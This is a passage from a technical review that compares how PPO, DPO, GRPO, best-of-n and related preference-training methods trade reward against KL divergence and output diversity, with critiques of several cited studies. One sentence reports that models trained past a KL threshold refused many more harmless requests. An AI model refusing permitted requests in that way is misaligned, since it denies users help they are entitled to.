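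The direction of the penalty can still matter in practice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that a small model trained on mathematics did better with a reverse-KL penalty than with a forward one, and suggests this was probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. This result is compatible with the argument of GX-Chen and colleagues, which is only that direction matters less than the strength of the penalty, the rewards and the reference probabilities.

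Their own experiment with a language model produced a collapse that their theory doesn't fully explain. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either digit. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single digit. Most settled on 1, which the untrained model already favoured. But the optimum keeps the untrained model's odds between equally rewarded digits, so it can't explain the runs that settled on 2, and it explains those that settled on 1 only if the untrained model almost never wrote 2. The training process must have narrowed the output further, and this extra narrowing could well differ between PPO and DPO.

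GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards to obtain a broader target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of every output above a quality threshold in proportion to how unlikely the output is under the reference model. The increase is just large enough to make all these outputs equally likely at the optimum. In the digit task, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still received nearly the full reward.

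Results on open-ended chat were mixed. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with MARA, GRPO and RLOO, a related reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured reward and diversity but did not equalise KL. Word-based diversity (EAD) was 0.50 for GRPO, 0.51 for RLOO and 0.54 to 0.57 for the two versions of MARA. Semantic diversity was 0.22 in the untrained model and about 0.19 in all the trained ones. MARA makes good outputs equally likely as strings of words, but this did not make their meanings more varied.

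MARA also shows how ranking methods by reward and KL can count against diversity. On the lighthouse prompt, its target would give all eleven good stories the same probability, so a second request would return a different story 91 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the model that earns the full reward at the lowest KL. Both models earn the same reward, but the more varied one has a KL of 2.0 nats instead of 1.6, so it would look worse on a plot of reward against KL.

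## Experiments that plot reward against KL

If PPO and DPO both reached the shared optimum, their reward–KL frontiers would coincide. The paper that introduced DPO found DPO's frontier well above PPO's, but did not measure diversity. A follow-up paper also found DPO's frontier higher on the same task, and measured diversity only for DPO and its variants.

### The original DPO frontier

In the film-review experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, the model continued a review from its first two to eight tokens, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the result was. The reference model was GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on reviews from the film site IMDb. It produced four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. The classifier ranked the four, which gave six preference pairs per opening and 150,000 in total.

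DPO trained on these pairs, while PPO used either a reward model fitted to the same pairs or the classifier itself as its source of reward. The version that used the classifier, PPO-GT (for "ground truth"), was run both off the shelf and with normalised rewards and extra tuning. PPO's KL targets ranged from 3 to 12 nats. Across all 22 runs, DPO earned the highest reward at every KL, ahead even of PPO-GT. The experiment did not measure diversity for either method.

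PPO-GT should have been hard to beat because it trained directly on the reward plotted on the vertical axis. DPO learned only which of two continuations scored higher, not by how much. The pairs also broke the Bradley–Terry assumption behind DPO, because the higher-scoring continuation was always preferred, whether the scores were 0.51 and 0.50 or 0.99 and 0.01. Only infinite reward gaps fit such data perfectly, so DPO's end point depended on when training stopped. If DPO still finished above PPO-GT, PPO-GT must have stopped short of its optimum.

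The reward gap between DPO and PPO-GT also gives a minimum for PPO-GT's distance from the optimum. When a model and the optimum have the same KL from the reference, the model's KL from the optimum equals its reward shortfall divided by the optimum's β. If β is 0.1 and DPO scores 0.05 higher than PPO-GT at the same KL, PPO-GT is at least 0.5 nats from the optimum, and further if DPO also falls short. PPO-GT's outputs could therefore have been more or less varied than the optimum's.

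On its other tasks, the paper compared the methods by win rate, without KL. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts (at temperature 0.25) to PPO's (at temperature 0) 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither method used in training, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36 per cent of the time and PPO's 26 per cent. These comparisons did not equalise KL, so DPO may have won partly by moving further from the reference model than PPO did, or despite moving less.

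In the summarisation experiments, DPO's win rate held up much better than PPO's as the sampling temperature rose, which bears indirectly on diversity. Human raters preferred PPO's temperature-1 summaries to its temperature-0 summaries only 17 per cent of the time. A model at temperature 0 always gives the same answer to a given prompt, so getting any variety from this PPO model meant accepting much worse summaries.

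DPO's stability could mean either that its summaries were varied and all good or that they hardly varied. Suppose one model typically gives its most likely next token a probability of 0.999 and another gives it 0.8. At temperature 1, the first samples a different token about once in a thousand tokens and the second about once in five. The first would look robust to temperature only because its output had little variety. Measuring the diversity of the sampled summaries would have distinguished between these explanations.

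### A repeat on the same task

In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) generalised DPO to penalties other than reverse KL and called the result f-DPO. In ordinary DPO, the implicit reward of an output is β log u, where u = π/π_ref is the factor by which training has changed the output's probability. With a forward-KL penalty, the implicit reward becomes −β/u. They also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a compromise between the two directions of KL, and α-divergences, which range from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1.

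The first experiment repeated the film-review comparison with GPT-2-large and the same classifier. PPO again used the classifier as its reward, with penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. One version of PPO subtracted the penalty from the reward, which is the usual practice, and another added it to the loss as a separate term. DPO and its variants used a β of 0.1. On plots of reward against divergence, they did better than both versions of PPO.

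For forward KL, JSD and the α-divergences, PPO did better with the penalty in the loss than in the reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalties. If an output is ten times as likely under the reference model as under the trained one, the reverse-KL term adds 2.3β to its reward, while the forward-KL term subtracts 23β. At a ratio of 100, the figures are 4.6β and about 460β. PPO relies on a value network to predict rewards, which is difficult when they vary so widely.

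Other researchers reproduced DPO's lead, but their repeat is weak evidence that the lead is general, because it used the same model, reviews and classifier as the original experiment, and its DPO code was adapted from the original code. All the runs also used a reward that a program could compute exactly. In ordinary preference training, PPO depends on a learned reward model and DPO on noisy human choices, and errors in either could change the order of the curves.

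DPO's advantage over PPO in the film-review experiments could also come from how PPO was implemented. Amini and colleagues substantially moved a reinforcement learning method's reward-KL frontier just by changing how they estimated the KL gradient, and Wang and colleagues did so by moving a penalty from the reward to the loss. The film-review experiments therefore establish that DPO beat these particular PPO runs at equal KL, but not that it beats PPO in general.

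### Diversity within the DPO family

On the film reviews, Wang and colleagues also plotted reward against entropy for the DPO variants. Reverse KL gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest, with JSD in between. They reported no entropy for PPO, so the experiment can't show whether DPO, which had the better frontier, produced more varied outputs than PPO or less varied ones.

They measured diversity in more detail on HH, a dataset of dialogues in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies from an AI assistant. They trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model, with each variant of DPO. For each test prompt they sampled 25 responses at temperature 1, drawing each token from the most likely choices that together made up 95 per cent of the probability. Accuracy is how often a model ranks the preferred reply above the rejected one, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

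| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Distinct word pairs | Distinct single words | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.880 |
| JSD | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.159 | 0.021 | 0.878 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.199 | 0.026 | 0.849 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.206 | 0.028 | 0.841 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.202 | 0.027 | 0.839 |
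| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.210 | 0.029 | 0.834 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers can trade accuracy for diversity by choosing a different penalty, but the accuracies are less precise than they look. All six are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs. If so, reverse KL and JSD differ by a single pair, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Forward KL's 54.30 per cent would be 139 correct out of 256, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

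This suggests a simpler explanation for the extra diversity, which the loss function makes plausible: the forward-KL model may have learned little and stayed close to the reference model. In ordinary DPO with β at 0.1, the odds between a preferred and a rejected output have to shift by a factor of about 22,000 before the term inside the logistic function reaches 1. With the forward-KL version, it is enough to cut the rejected output's probability to one eleventh of its value under the reference model, which gives the preferred output an implicit reward of −0.1 and the rejected one −1.1. At the same β, the forward-KL loss therefore stops changing the model much earlier.

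Two effects could explain the results in the table. Forward KL may preserve variety at a given distance from the reference model, or it may just keep the model closer to it. The published comparison does not separate these effects because it varied the penalty without equalising KL. One could separate them by training ordinary DPO at several larger values of β and comparing it with the forward-KL model at the same measured reverse KL.

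For ordinary DPO, raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.4 increased the share of distinct word pairs from 0.15 to 0.66, while switching to forward KL increased it only to 0.21. Much of the variety at 1.4 may be nonsense, which also scores well on distinct words. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduced the share of distinct word pairs to 0.06, as expected, but Self-BLEU fell slightly, from 0.880 to 0.867, which indicates more diversity.

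Wang and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on dialogue by asking GPT-4 to judge pairs of answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. DPO did as well as PPO or better. In one example, the JSD version of DPO answered a question about molecular biology by repeating the same sentence about ribosomes several times. GPT-4 noted the repetition but still preferred DPO's answer because PPO's was less accurate. The win rate from these comparisons doesn't measure how varied a model's answers are.

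### Two online methods with matching frontiers

Different algorithms can also produce nearly the same frontier. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with a new algorithm, KLQ. Like PPO, KLQ trains on fresh samples from the model. For each token, it adds β log(π/π_ref) to a value estimate and treats the sum as a prediction of the reward still to come, net of the KL penalty. It then adjusts the model to reduce the squared error of these predictions. KLQ therefore uses a token-level version of DPO's link between log ratios and rewards.

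The researchers trained Pythia models with 1 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and HH dialogues, using PPO and KLQ with a range of KL coefficients. At the end of each run, they measured reward and KL on held-out prompts. PPO and KLQ had very similar curves of reward against KL on both datasets. The curves were noisy, and reward did not always rise with KL. Each run used 75,000 samples and took about five hours on four GPUs, and the researchers call the experiments preliminary. They kept default settings that others had tuned for PPO, so KLQ may have more room to improve.

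KLQ, like DPO, writes rewards as log ratios, but it did not produce a better frontier than PPO. This suggests that DPO's lead over PPO in the film-review experiments may have had other causes, such as the PPO implementation or the training data. The evidence is weak because the two comparisons used different tasks and models.

The outputs of the two algorithms seem to have differed despite the matching curves. Brown and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to compare completions from the final models, and KLQ had the higher win rate at every KL coefficient on both datasets. They showed each pair in both orders but used only 32 prompts per dataset, so a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. They also reused the same prompts at every coefficient, which makes the agreement between coefficients weaker evidence. If the preference is real, it reflects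 a difference that reward and KL do not measure. That difference could be in the quality of single answers rather than in diversity, which the study did not measure.

### Best-of-n on the same axis

Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across algorithms. Best-of-n illustrates the difficulty because its KL grows so slowly with n. By the usual formula, matching PPO at the KL targets in the film-review experiment would take the following numbers of samples for every answer:

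| KL (nats) | Samples per answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 54 |
| 6 | about 1,100 |
| 9 | about 22,000 |
| 12 | about 440,000 |

In practice, best-of-n competes with PPO and DPO only at the low end of their KL range. When Rafailov and colleagues tested it on dialogue and summarization, performance levelled off after roughly 64 to 128 samples, or 3.2 to 3.9 nats. On dialogue, a publicly available PPO model did no better than an untuned base model with any prompt or temperature they tried, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, reasoning that both methods optimise the same reward. The substitution may be fair for quality, but diversity depends on how far and in what way a model has moved from its reference model, and they had no measured KL for a comparable PPO model.

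Best-of-n and a trained model can reach the same KL for different reasons. All of best-of-n's KL comes from choosing outputs by reward, while a trained model can also acquire habits unrelated to reward. Suppose the reference model opens 1 per cent of its answers with "Great question", and a trained model opens every answer that way but otherwise writes as the reference model does after that opening. Its KL is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, yet the content of its answers may be as varied as before. Best-of-n reaches the same KL at about n = 270, where it keeps only the highest-scoring of 270 answers, which could narrow the content a great deal.

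The reverse is also possible. If the reward model mainly rewards tone, best-of-270 might change the tone and leave the ideas alone, while a trained model might use its 4.6 nats to always propose the same idea. Equal KL limits the total change in both cases, but the changes can still be of different kinds.

### Raising the diversity of PPO

Some researchers have tried to increase diversity without changing the basic method. Their results show how much diversity can change at a similar reward, though they usually fix β and let KL vary.

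*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) added a curiosity bonus to PPO. A small network predicts how each new token will change the reference model's internal representation of the text. When the trained model picks a token other than its most probable one, which happens for about a fifth of tokens, it receives a bonus proportional to the prediction error. The network keeps learning during training, so the model's frequent choices become predictable and lose their bonus.

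They trained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. For about 2,000 prompts per dataset, they sampled ten answers each at temperature 1 and measured per-input diversity. These are the results for the smaller of two Gemma models on the summaries:

| Model | EAD | Sentence-BERT distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.52 |
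| PPO | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| PPO with curiosity bonus | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

The bonus restored about 40 per cent of the lost EAD but only 18 per cent of the lost semantic diversity. Across the four models, it restored 6 to 18 per cent of the lost semantic diversity on summaries and 17 to 48 per cent on instructions. Reward stayed level or rose in six of the eight comparisons and fell by at most 0.03 in the other two. Plain PPO had therefore lost more diversity than its reward required.

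Sun and colleagues used the same β for both models in each pair (0.1 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.05 otherwise), but they did not equalise KL. The bonus changes the reward that PPO maximises, so the same β may well give a different KL. Extra entropy can come from a smaller KL or from outputs that are less likely under the reference model, and one would have to measure KL to know which happened here.

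When they raised the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.075 on the smaller Gemma model, diversity rose and reward fell, both with and without the curiosity bonus. The bonus itself raised diversity without lowering reward, so it is unlikely to have acted merely as a stronger KL penalty. The test does not show how diverse the models with and without the bonus would be at the same KL.

Rewarding diversity directly worked less well. Sun and colleagues also tested an earlier method that rewards the model for low Self-BLEU and high Sentence-BERT distance between its outputs. On summaries, they gave Sentence-BERT distance a nonzero weight for three of the four models. All three produced summaries that were more alike in meaning than plain PPO's, even though they used a larger share of distinct n-grams. Evidently, a model can improve on a word-based measure while its outputs become less varied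 in meaning, even when the training objective includes semantic variety.

*Escaping Policy Contraction* measures the support retention ratio, which is the share of the reference model's outputs that still have a non-negligible probability after training. Its method, contraction-aware PPO, looks for updates that improve reward, entropy and KL together, and a controller steers the entropy of the next-token distribution towards a target. In tests with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on three preference datasets, the method raised the win rate by 2 to 4 percentage points and the retention ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 compared with PPO. The comparison did not hold KL equal between the two methods.

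The retention ratio measures the loss of outputs, which reverse KL largely misses because outputs that disappear add nothing to it. The two are still related, because a model that keeps only a share s of the reference model's outputs and drops the rest must have a KL of at least log(1/s). At a KL of 2.3 nats, the ratio can therefore fall to 0.1, but another model with the same KL could retain far more by making some outputs rare instead of dropping them.

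But the ratio doesn't measure how evenly a model uses what it retains. Both lighthouse models have a retention ratio of 0.1, although one always generates the same story and the other generates any of ten. A higher ratio is evidence of wider coverage, but a user who asks for several answers may still get the same one most of the time.

### Raising the diversity of DPO

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning, the variant of DPO with a separate entropy weight α, by fine-tuning the open chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH preferences. They kept β at 0.1 and raised α in steps from 0.1, which is ordinary DPO, to 1.1. They compared the results with ordinary DPO sampled at temperatures from 1 to 1.5, and with three common ways of removing unlikely tokens at high temperatures, but not with PPO.

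The Soft Preference Learning experiments measured three kinds of diversity on 500 prompts with 16 responses each. These were semantic distance, logical disagreement and variety of content, and a language model judged the last two. Each was plotted against three measures of quality: the win rate on a chat benchmark, the score from a separate reward model, and cross-entropy to the reference model. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with higher temperature on all nine plots, and beat every sampling method on six.

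In the opening example of the Soft Preference Learning paper, the DPO model, asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, often reused the doctor's name and the family relationship. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied more, but code fragments and stray symbols appeared in the text. Soft Preference Learning with α set to twice β varied the stories with much less of this stray text.

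The experiment held β fixed but let KL vary. The cross-entropy plots can't replace a reward–KL frontier, because KL equals cross-entropy minus entropy. If two models have the same cross-entropy, the one with higher entropy has the lower KL. Some of the models that show the method's advantage on these plots could therefore have stayed closer to the reference.

KL can fall and then rise as α increases. Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and ordinary DPO shifts them to 0.99 and 0.01, a KL of 0.07 nats. At the optimum, doubling α brings the probabilities back to about 0.91 and 0.09, and KL falls almost to zero. Raising α to eleven times β, the highest setting in the experiment, gives 0.60 and 0.40, with a KL of 0.31 nats. The model is then more varied than the reference model, but also further from it than the ordinary DPO model is.

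The extra variety helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts. In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and let it try school mathematics problems up to 128 times each. On the hard problems, Soft Preference Learning solved as many with 84 attempts as ordinary DPO did with 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, because concentrating on the most likely approach usually worked.

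## Experiments that measure diversity without equalising KL

Few researchers have trained PPO and DPO from the same supervised model and then measured the diversity of the outputs. Two groups did so in 2026, and a 2023 study did it for PPO and best-of-n. All three compared models at whatever KL their training reached, so a difference in diversity could come from the method or from how far each model had moved from the supervised model.

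### PPO on Reddit summaries

Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons and used it for PPO (β = 0.05) and best-of-16 sampling. They did not train a DPO model. To measure per-input diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

PPO produced much lower per-input diversity than supervised fine-tuning on EAD and Sentence-BERT distance, while NLI diversity hardly differed. The researchers repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of open models, at five sizes:

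| OPT parameters | Sentence-BERT distance, supervised | Sentence-BERT distance, PPO | EAD, supervised | EAD, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

Sixteen copies of one summary would have an EAD of about 1/16, or 0.06, so the largest PPO model wrote almost the same summary of a post every time. Its summaries of different posts still differed as much as the supervised model's by across-input Sentence-BERT distance, which was 0.73 for both.

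The paper doesn't report KL for the OPT models, but a collapse this complete implies a large KL. A model that always writes the same summary has zero entropy, so its KL equals the negative log probability of that summary under the reference model. If the summary has 30 tokens and the reference model gives each a probability of one half, the KL is about 21 nats. With β at 0.05, the penalty is only about one point of reward, so any larger gain in reward outweighs it.

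Diversity collapsed even with a poor reward model. In a side experiment on reward-model training, the smallest OPT reward model picked the preferred summary 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, yet PPO at that size still cut Sentence-BERT distance from 0.50 to 0.15. Maximising almost any fixed score shifts probability towards the outputs that score highest, so a human preference for similar summaries can't fully explain the collapse.

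β also does not predict how much diversity PPO removes. Sun and colleagues mostly used the same β of 0.05 on the same Reddit task, but their four models lost much less diversity than OPT did. PPO lowered their Sentence-BERT distances from 0.44–0.46 to 0.24–0.33, whereas OPT's fell to 0.06–0.15.

Differences in diversity may also depend on the task. Kirk and colleagues also tested ready-made instruction-following models from AlpacaFarm, a public framework for preference training, and saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect that their measures suit short texts better than long ones, and note that PPO models tend to write longer answers.

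### Why a stronger penalty lowered diversity

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA on the summaries at several values of the KL coefficient β. Higher values gave less varied summaries of each post, and the summaries were generally worse. A higher β might have been expected to restore some diversity, because the KL penalty keeps a model close to its more varied reference model.

The trend could be due to chance, because the error bars show the spread across posts, not across repeated training runs. But in the OPT experiments the researchers saw little variation between random seeds.

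Another possibility is that the higher penalties failed to lower KL. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this less likely. In its similar sweep on the same Reddit task, with a 1-billion-parameter model and a variant of GRPO, raising β kept the model at lower KL.

If KL also fell in the LLaMA sweep, and entropy fell along with the measured diversity, then cross-entropy must have fallen by more than KL did, because entropy is cross-entropy minus KL. In that case, the models trained with a stronger penalty wrote summaries that were more probable under the reference model but less varied.

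This can happen even at the optimum. Suppose the reference model writes one safe summary 20 per cent of the time, a thousand better but unusual ones 0.1 per cent of the time in total, and poor summaries otherwise. The reward is 1 for the safe summary, 2 for each unusual one and 0 for the poor ones. With β at 0.125, the optimal policy writes one of the unusual summaries 94 per cent of the time. Doubling β to 0.25 lowers their share to 20 per cent and raises the safe summary's from 6 to 74 per cent. The stronger penalty lowers both quality and diversity, as in the LLaMA sweep. Raising β much further would restore the reference model's variety, but also its poor summaries.

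Another possible cause is noisy training. Kirk and colleagues rescaled the advantages to a standard size, which magnifies noise when a strong penalty cancels most of the differences in reward. Noisy updates can make a model's outputs less diverse even when the rewards don't favour less diverse outputs. This may have happened in GX-Chen and colleagues' digit experiment, where nearly every ordinary run settled on one of two equally rewarded digits.

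The separate entropy weight in Soft Preference Learning, a DPO variant, also did not always work as the theory predicts. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) found that Soft Preference Learning usually gave more diversity than standard preference training, but on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it gave the lowest diversity of all the methods compared. The paper attributes this to unstable optimisation.

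Sun and colleagues saw diversity rise when they increased β from 0.05 to 0.075. The two results need not conflict, because in the example above a higher β can lower or raise diversity depending on which two values of β are compared. Measuring reward, KL and cross-entropy for each model in the LLaMA sweep would help separate the explanations. A model with much more KL than its reward required would point to noisy training, while one close to the reward–KL frontier would fit the explanation based on the optimum. Until then, the sweep is a reason not to assume that a model with lower KL is more diverse.

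### PPO and DPO on four kinds of data

In their domain-shift study, Karouzos and colleagues compared PPO, DPO, GRPO and two other methods. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested how well it summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They calculated all the diversity scores from 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles.

They varied the data in both stages of training. In one setting, supervised fine-tuning and preference training both used Reddit posts. In two others, fine-tuning used a mixture of Reddit and news or only news, while the preferences still came from Reddit. For the pseudo-labelled setting, both stages used news articles, and a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote the preferred summaries. These are the Sentence-BERT distances:

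| Training data | Supervised | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Mixed fine-tuning, Reddit preferences | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| News fine-tuning, Reddit preferences | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Pseudo-labelled news | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

DPO's outputs were slightly more varied than PPO's with Reddit data, less varied with the mixture, about equally varied after fine-tuning on news, and far less varied with pseudo-labels. EAD showed the same pattern. Changing the data was therefore enough to reverse which algorithm produced more varied outputs.

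The researchers used mostly the same training settings for PPO, GRPO and DPO. They set β to 0.1, trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) for one pass through the data, and evaluated the final checkpoint. But the learning rate was ten times higher for DPO than for PPO and GRPO. The shared β also had a different effect in GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. If that standard deviation is 0.5, a β of 0.1 in GRPO works like a β of 0.05 on the original rewards.

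Win rates against human-written summaries roughly indicate how far each model moved. When trained only on Reddit data, the supervised model won 60 per cent of comparisons on Reddit posts. DPO raised this to 90 per cent and GRPO to 63, while PPO lowered it to 44. Karouzos and colleagues attribute PPO's decline partly to its known training instability. PPO's low diversity score of 0.21 may therefore reflect an unsuccessful run more than the method itself.

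On the news articles, the same models had nearly equal win rates of 60 per cent for PPO, 59 for GRPO and 58 for DPO, up from 36 for the supervised model. Sentence-BERT distance was 0.35 for GRPO, 0.21 for PPO and 0.24 for DPO, so PPO and DPO lost about twice as much semantic diversity as GRPO for a similar gain in quality. This comparison is only approximate, because the win rates were measured at temperature 0.7 and the diversity scores at temperature 1. If GRPO stayed closer to the reference model, its advantage might shrink or disappear at equal KL.

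KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single outputs labelled good or bad, lost still less. Trained on Reddit data, it won 81 per cent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 51 per cent on news articles, where its Sentence-BERT distance was 0.41.

With the same β and learning rate, DPO raised the win rate on Reddit posts from 60 to 90 per cent when it started from the model fine-tuned on Reddit, but only from 66 to 68 per cent when it started from the model fine-tuned on news. In the news setting, it also left Sentence-BERT distance, EAD and NLI diversity unchanged. The DPO model there probably stayed close to its reference model, so its tie with PPO is not evidence of how the two methods compare when both move further.

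With pseudo-labels, DPO's low diversity score of 0.07 was the same as the supervised model's before DPO began. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries had already removed the variety. PPO and GRPO then roughly tripled diversity. GRPO's win rate on news was 80 per cent, slightly below the supervised model's 83, so some of the added variety may have lowered quality.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that PPO and GRPO moved away from the larger model's templates partly because the KL penalty tied them to the reference model. But by their description, the reference model had itself learned from the larger model's summaries. The penalty would therefore have kept PPO and GRPO close to the templates, so something else must have moved them away. They also suggest training on fresh samples as a cause, which the results don't rule out.

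Unequal KL matters a great deal here because a model with zero KL from the reference model would score 0.07 whatever its training method, so PPO and GRPO could only become more varied by moving away from the reference. If DPO had moved less than they did, part of the gap between 0.07 and 0.22 would be due to the difference in KL. The effect is reversed with the Reddit data, where the reference model was the most varied and a method that barely moved from it would have kept most of its diversity.

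### PPO and DPO on general instructions

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared PPO and DPO on a different task. They started from a LLaMA 7B model fine-tuned on general instructions, and trained it further on preferences about helpfulness and safety. Besides PPO and DPO, they tested KTO, best-of-16 and ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference loss and uses no reference model. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperatures of 0.1 and 1. At temperature 1, the Sentence-BERT distances were as follows:

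| Test prompts | Supervised | PPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those in training | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.246 | 0.216 | 0.260 |
| AlpacaEval instructions | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.261 | 0.195 | 0.308 |
| Multi-step instructions | 0.211 | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.212 |
| Reddit posts to summarise | 0.370 | 0.340 | 0.362 | 0.346 | 0.375 |

PPO's answers were more varied than DPO's on all three sets of instructions and less varied on the Reddit posts. Janiak and colleagues conclude that preference training generally reduces diversity, with ORPO as the exception. The DPO and KTO scores support this, but PPO's were higher than the supervised model's on two of the four sets. At temperature 0.1, the differences between PPO and DPO nearly disappeared. For example, PPO scored 0.068 and DPO 0.069 on instructions like those in training.

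The paper's combined diversity score shows little difference between the methods, but its published values don't match their description. Janiak and colleagues describe the score as an average of Sentence-BERT distance, EAD and an NLI measure. The values equal the average of Sentence-BERT distance and EAD alone, except for Reddit posts at temperature 1, where they equal one minus that average. This reverses the ranking for Reddit posts: PPO's published score is higher than DPO's (0.416 against 0.394), but PPO's underlying average is lower (0.584 against 0.606). On the three sets of instructions, where the scores are not reversed, PPO scores 0.006 to 0.014 higher than DPO.

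PPO and DPO differ by only about 0.02 to 0.04 in Sentence-BERT distance, so the diversity scores need error bars. The researchers computed 95 per cent confidence intervals for win rates by resampling the test prompts 1,000 times, and the intervals for factuality were between 0.008 and 0.068 wide. The researchers didn't do this for diversity. Such intervals still wouldn't measure how much the scores vary between training runs of the same method.

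The settings also suggest that KL was unequal. Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO's penalty to keep KL below 6, because models above that level refused many more harmless requests, and settled on β = 0.4. They set DPO's β to 0.1 and report no limit on its KL. They also trained DPO for five passes through the data, and Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's KL kept rising within a single pass. If DPO ended with a higher KL from the supervised model, that alone could explain its lower diversity on the instructions.

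Answer length is another possible cause. A language model judge rated PPO's answers to the familiar instructions at least as concise as the reference answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for DPO's. Two long answers to the same question may share more content than two short ones, which would make their sentence vectors more similar.

PPO lost very little diversity here compared with the collapse of the OPT models. The stronger penalty may have helped, but Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful loss on instructions, where the models they tested came from another group. This suggests that the task or the way the measures treat long answers explains at least part of the difference.

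### Measured diversity of best-of-n

According to the theory, best-of-16 should lose about 1.8 nats of entropy per prompt if reward is unrelated to an output's probability under the reference model. That is probably a small share of a summary's entropy, but Sentence-BERT distance could fall by a larger share if the reward model mostly selects for content.

Kirk and colleagues published only across-input diversity for best-of-n. With LLaMA, best-of-16 scored at least as high as the supervised model on EAD and Sentence-BERT distance, while PPO scored slightly lower. PPO and best-of-16 used the same reward model, so the reward model alone does not explain PPO's lower diversity. Best-of-16 also had a higher win rate than PPO on summaries of both Reddit posts and news articles, though PPO did better on instructions.

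The OPT experiments used best-of-64, which has a KL of about 3.2 nats by the usual formula. Best-of-64 had an across-input Sentence-BERT distance of 0.71 or 0.72, compared with 0.73 or 0.74 for the supervised models. The drop was small but appeared at all five model sizes.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) also found no loss of diversity across inputs. It compared single samples with best-of-2 from models that add a hidden statistical watermark to their outputs, and measured distinct words as a share of all words. For Llama-3.1-8B, best-of-2 raised the share from 0.100 to 0.103 with one type of watermark and from 0.103 to 0.106 with another. This is a weak test, because best-of-2 has a KL of only 0.19 nats and the share also rises when answers get shorter.

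The paper argues that variety across a whole set of outputs is what users experience. That fits a person who asks many different questions, but someone who asks for ten story ideas experiences variety within one prompt, or per-input diversity. The paper also states that best-of-n reduces per-input diversity by definition, since it keeps one candidate and discards the rest. But per-input diversity is measured across the winners of several separate rounds, which may differ a great deal.

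Janiak and colleagues appear to give per-input diversity scores for best-of-16, but these almost exactly match the supervised model's. At temperature 0.1 all four scores are identical to three decimal places, and at temperature 1 three of the four are. The exception is AlpacaEval, where the table gives 0.536 for the supervised model and 0.526 for best-of-16. The supervised model's Sentence-BERT distance and EAD average 0.526, so 0.536 is probably a misprint. The detailed tables leave the diversity scores for best-of-16 blank. The most likely explanation is that the combined scores describe the 16 candidates before selection, in which case they don't measure the diversity of the selected answers.

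None of these experiments therefore tests the prediction for per-input diversity.

### Placing the models on a common KL axis

None of the three studies reports enough to compare PPO and DPO at equal KL. Janiak and colleagues give an upper limit on KL for PPO but no KL figure for DPO. Karouzos and colleagues report β for both methods, but not the KL each model reached.

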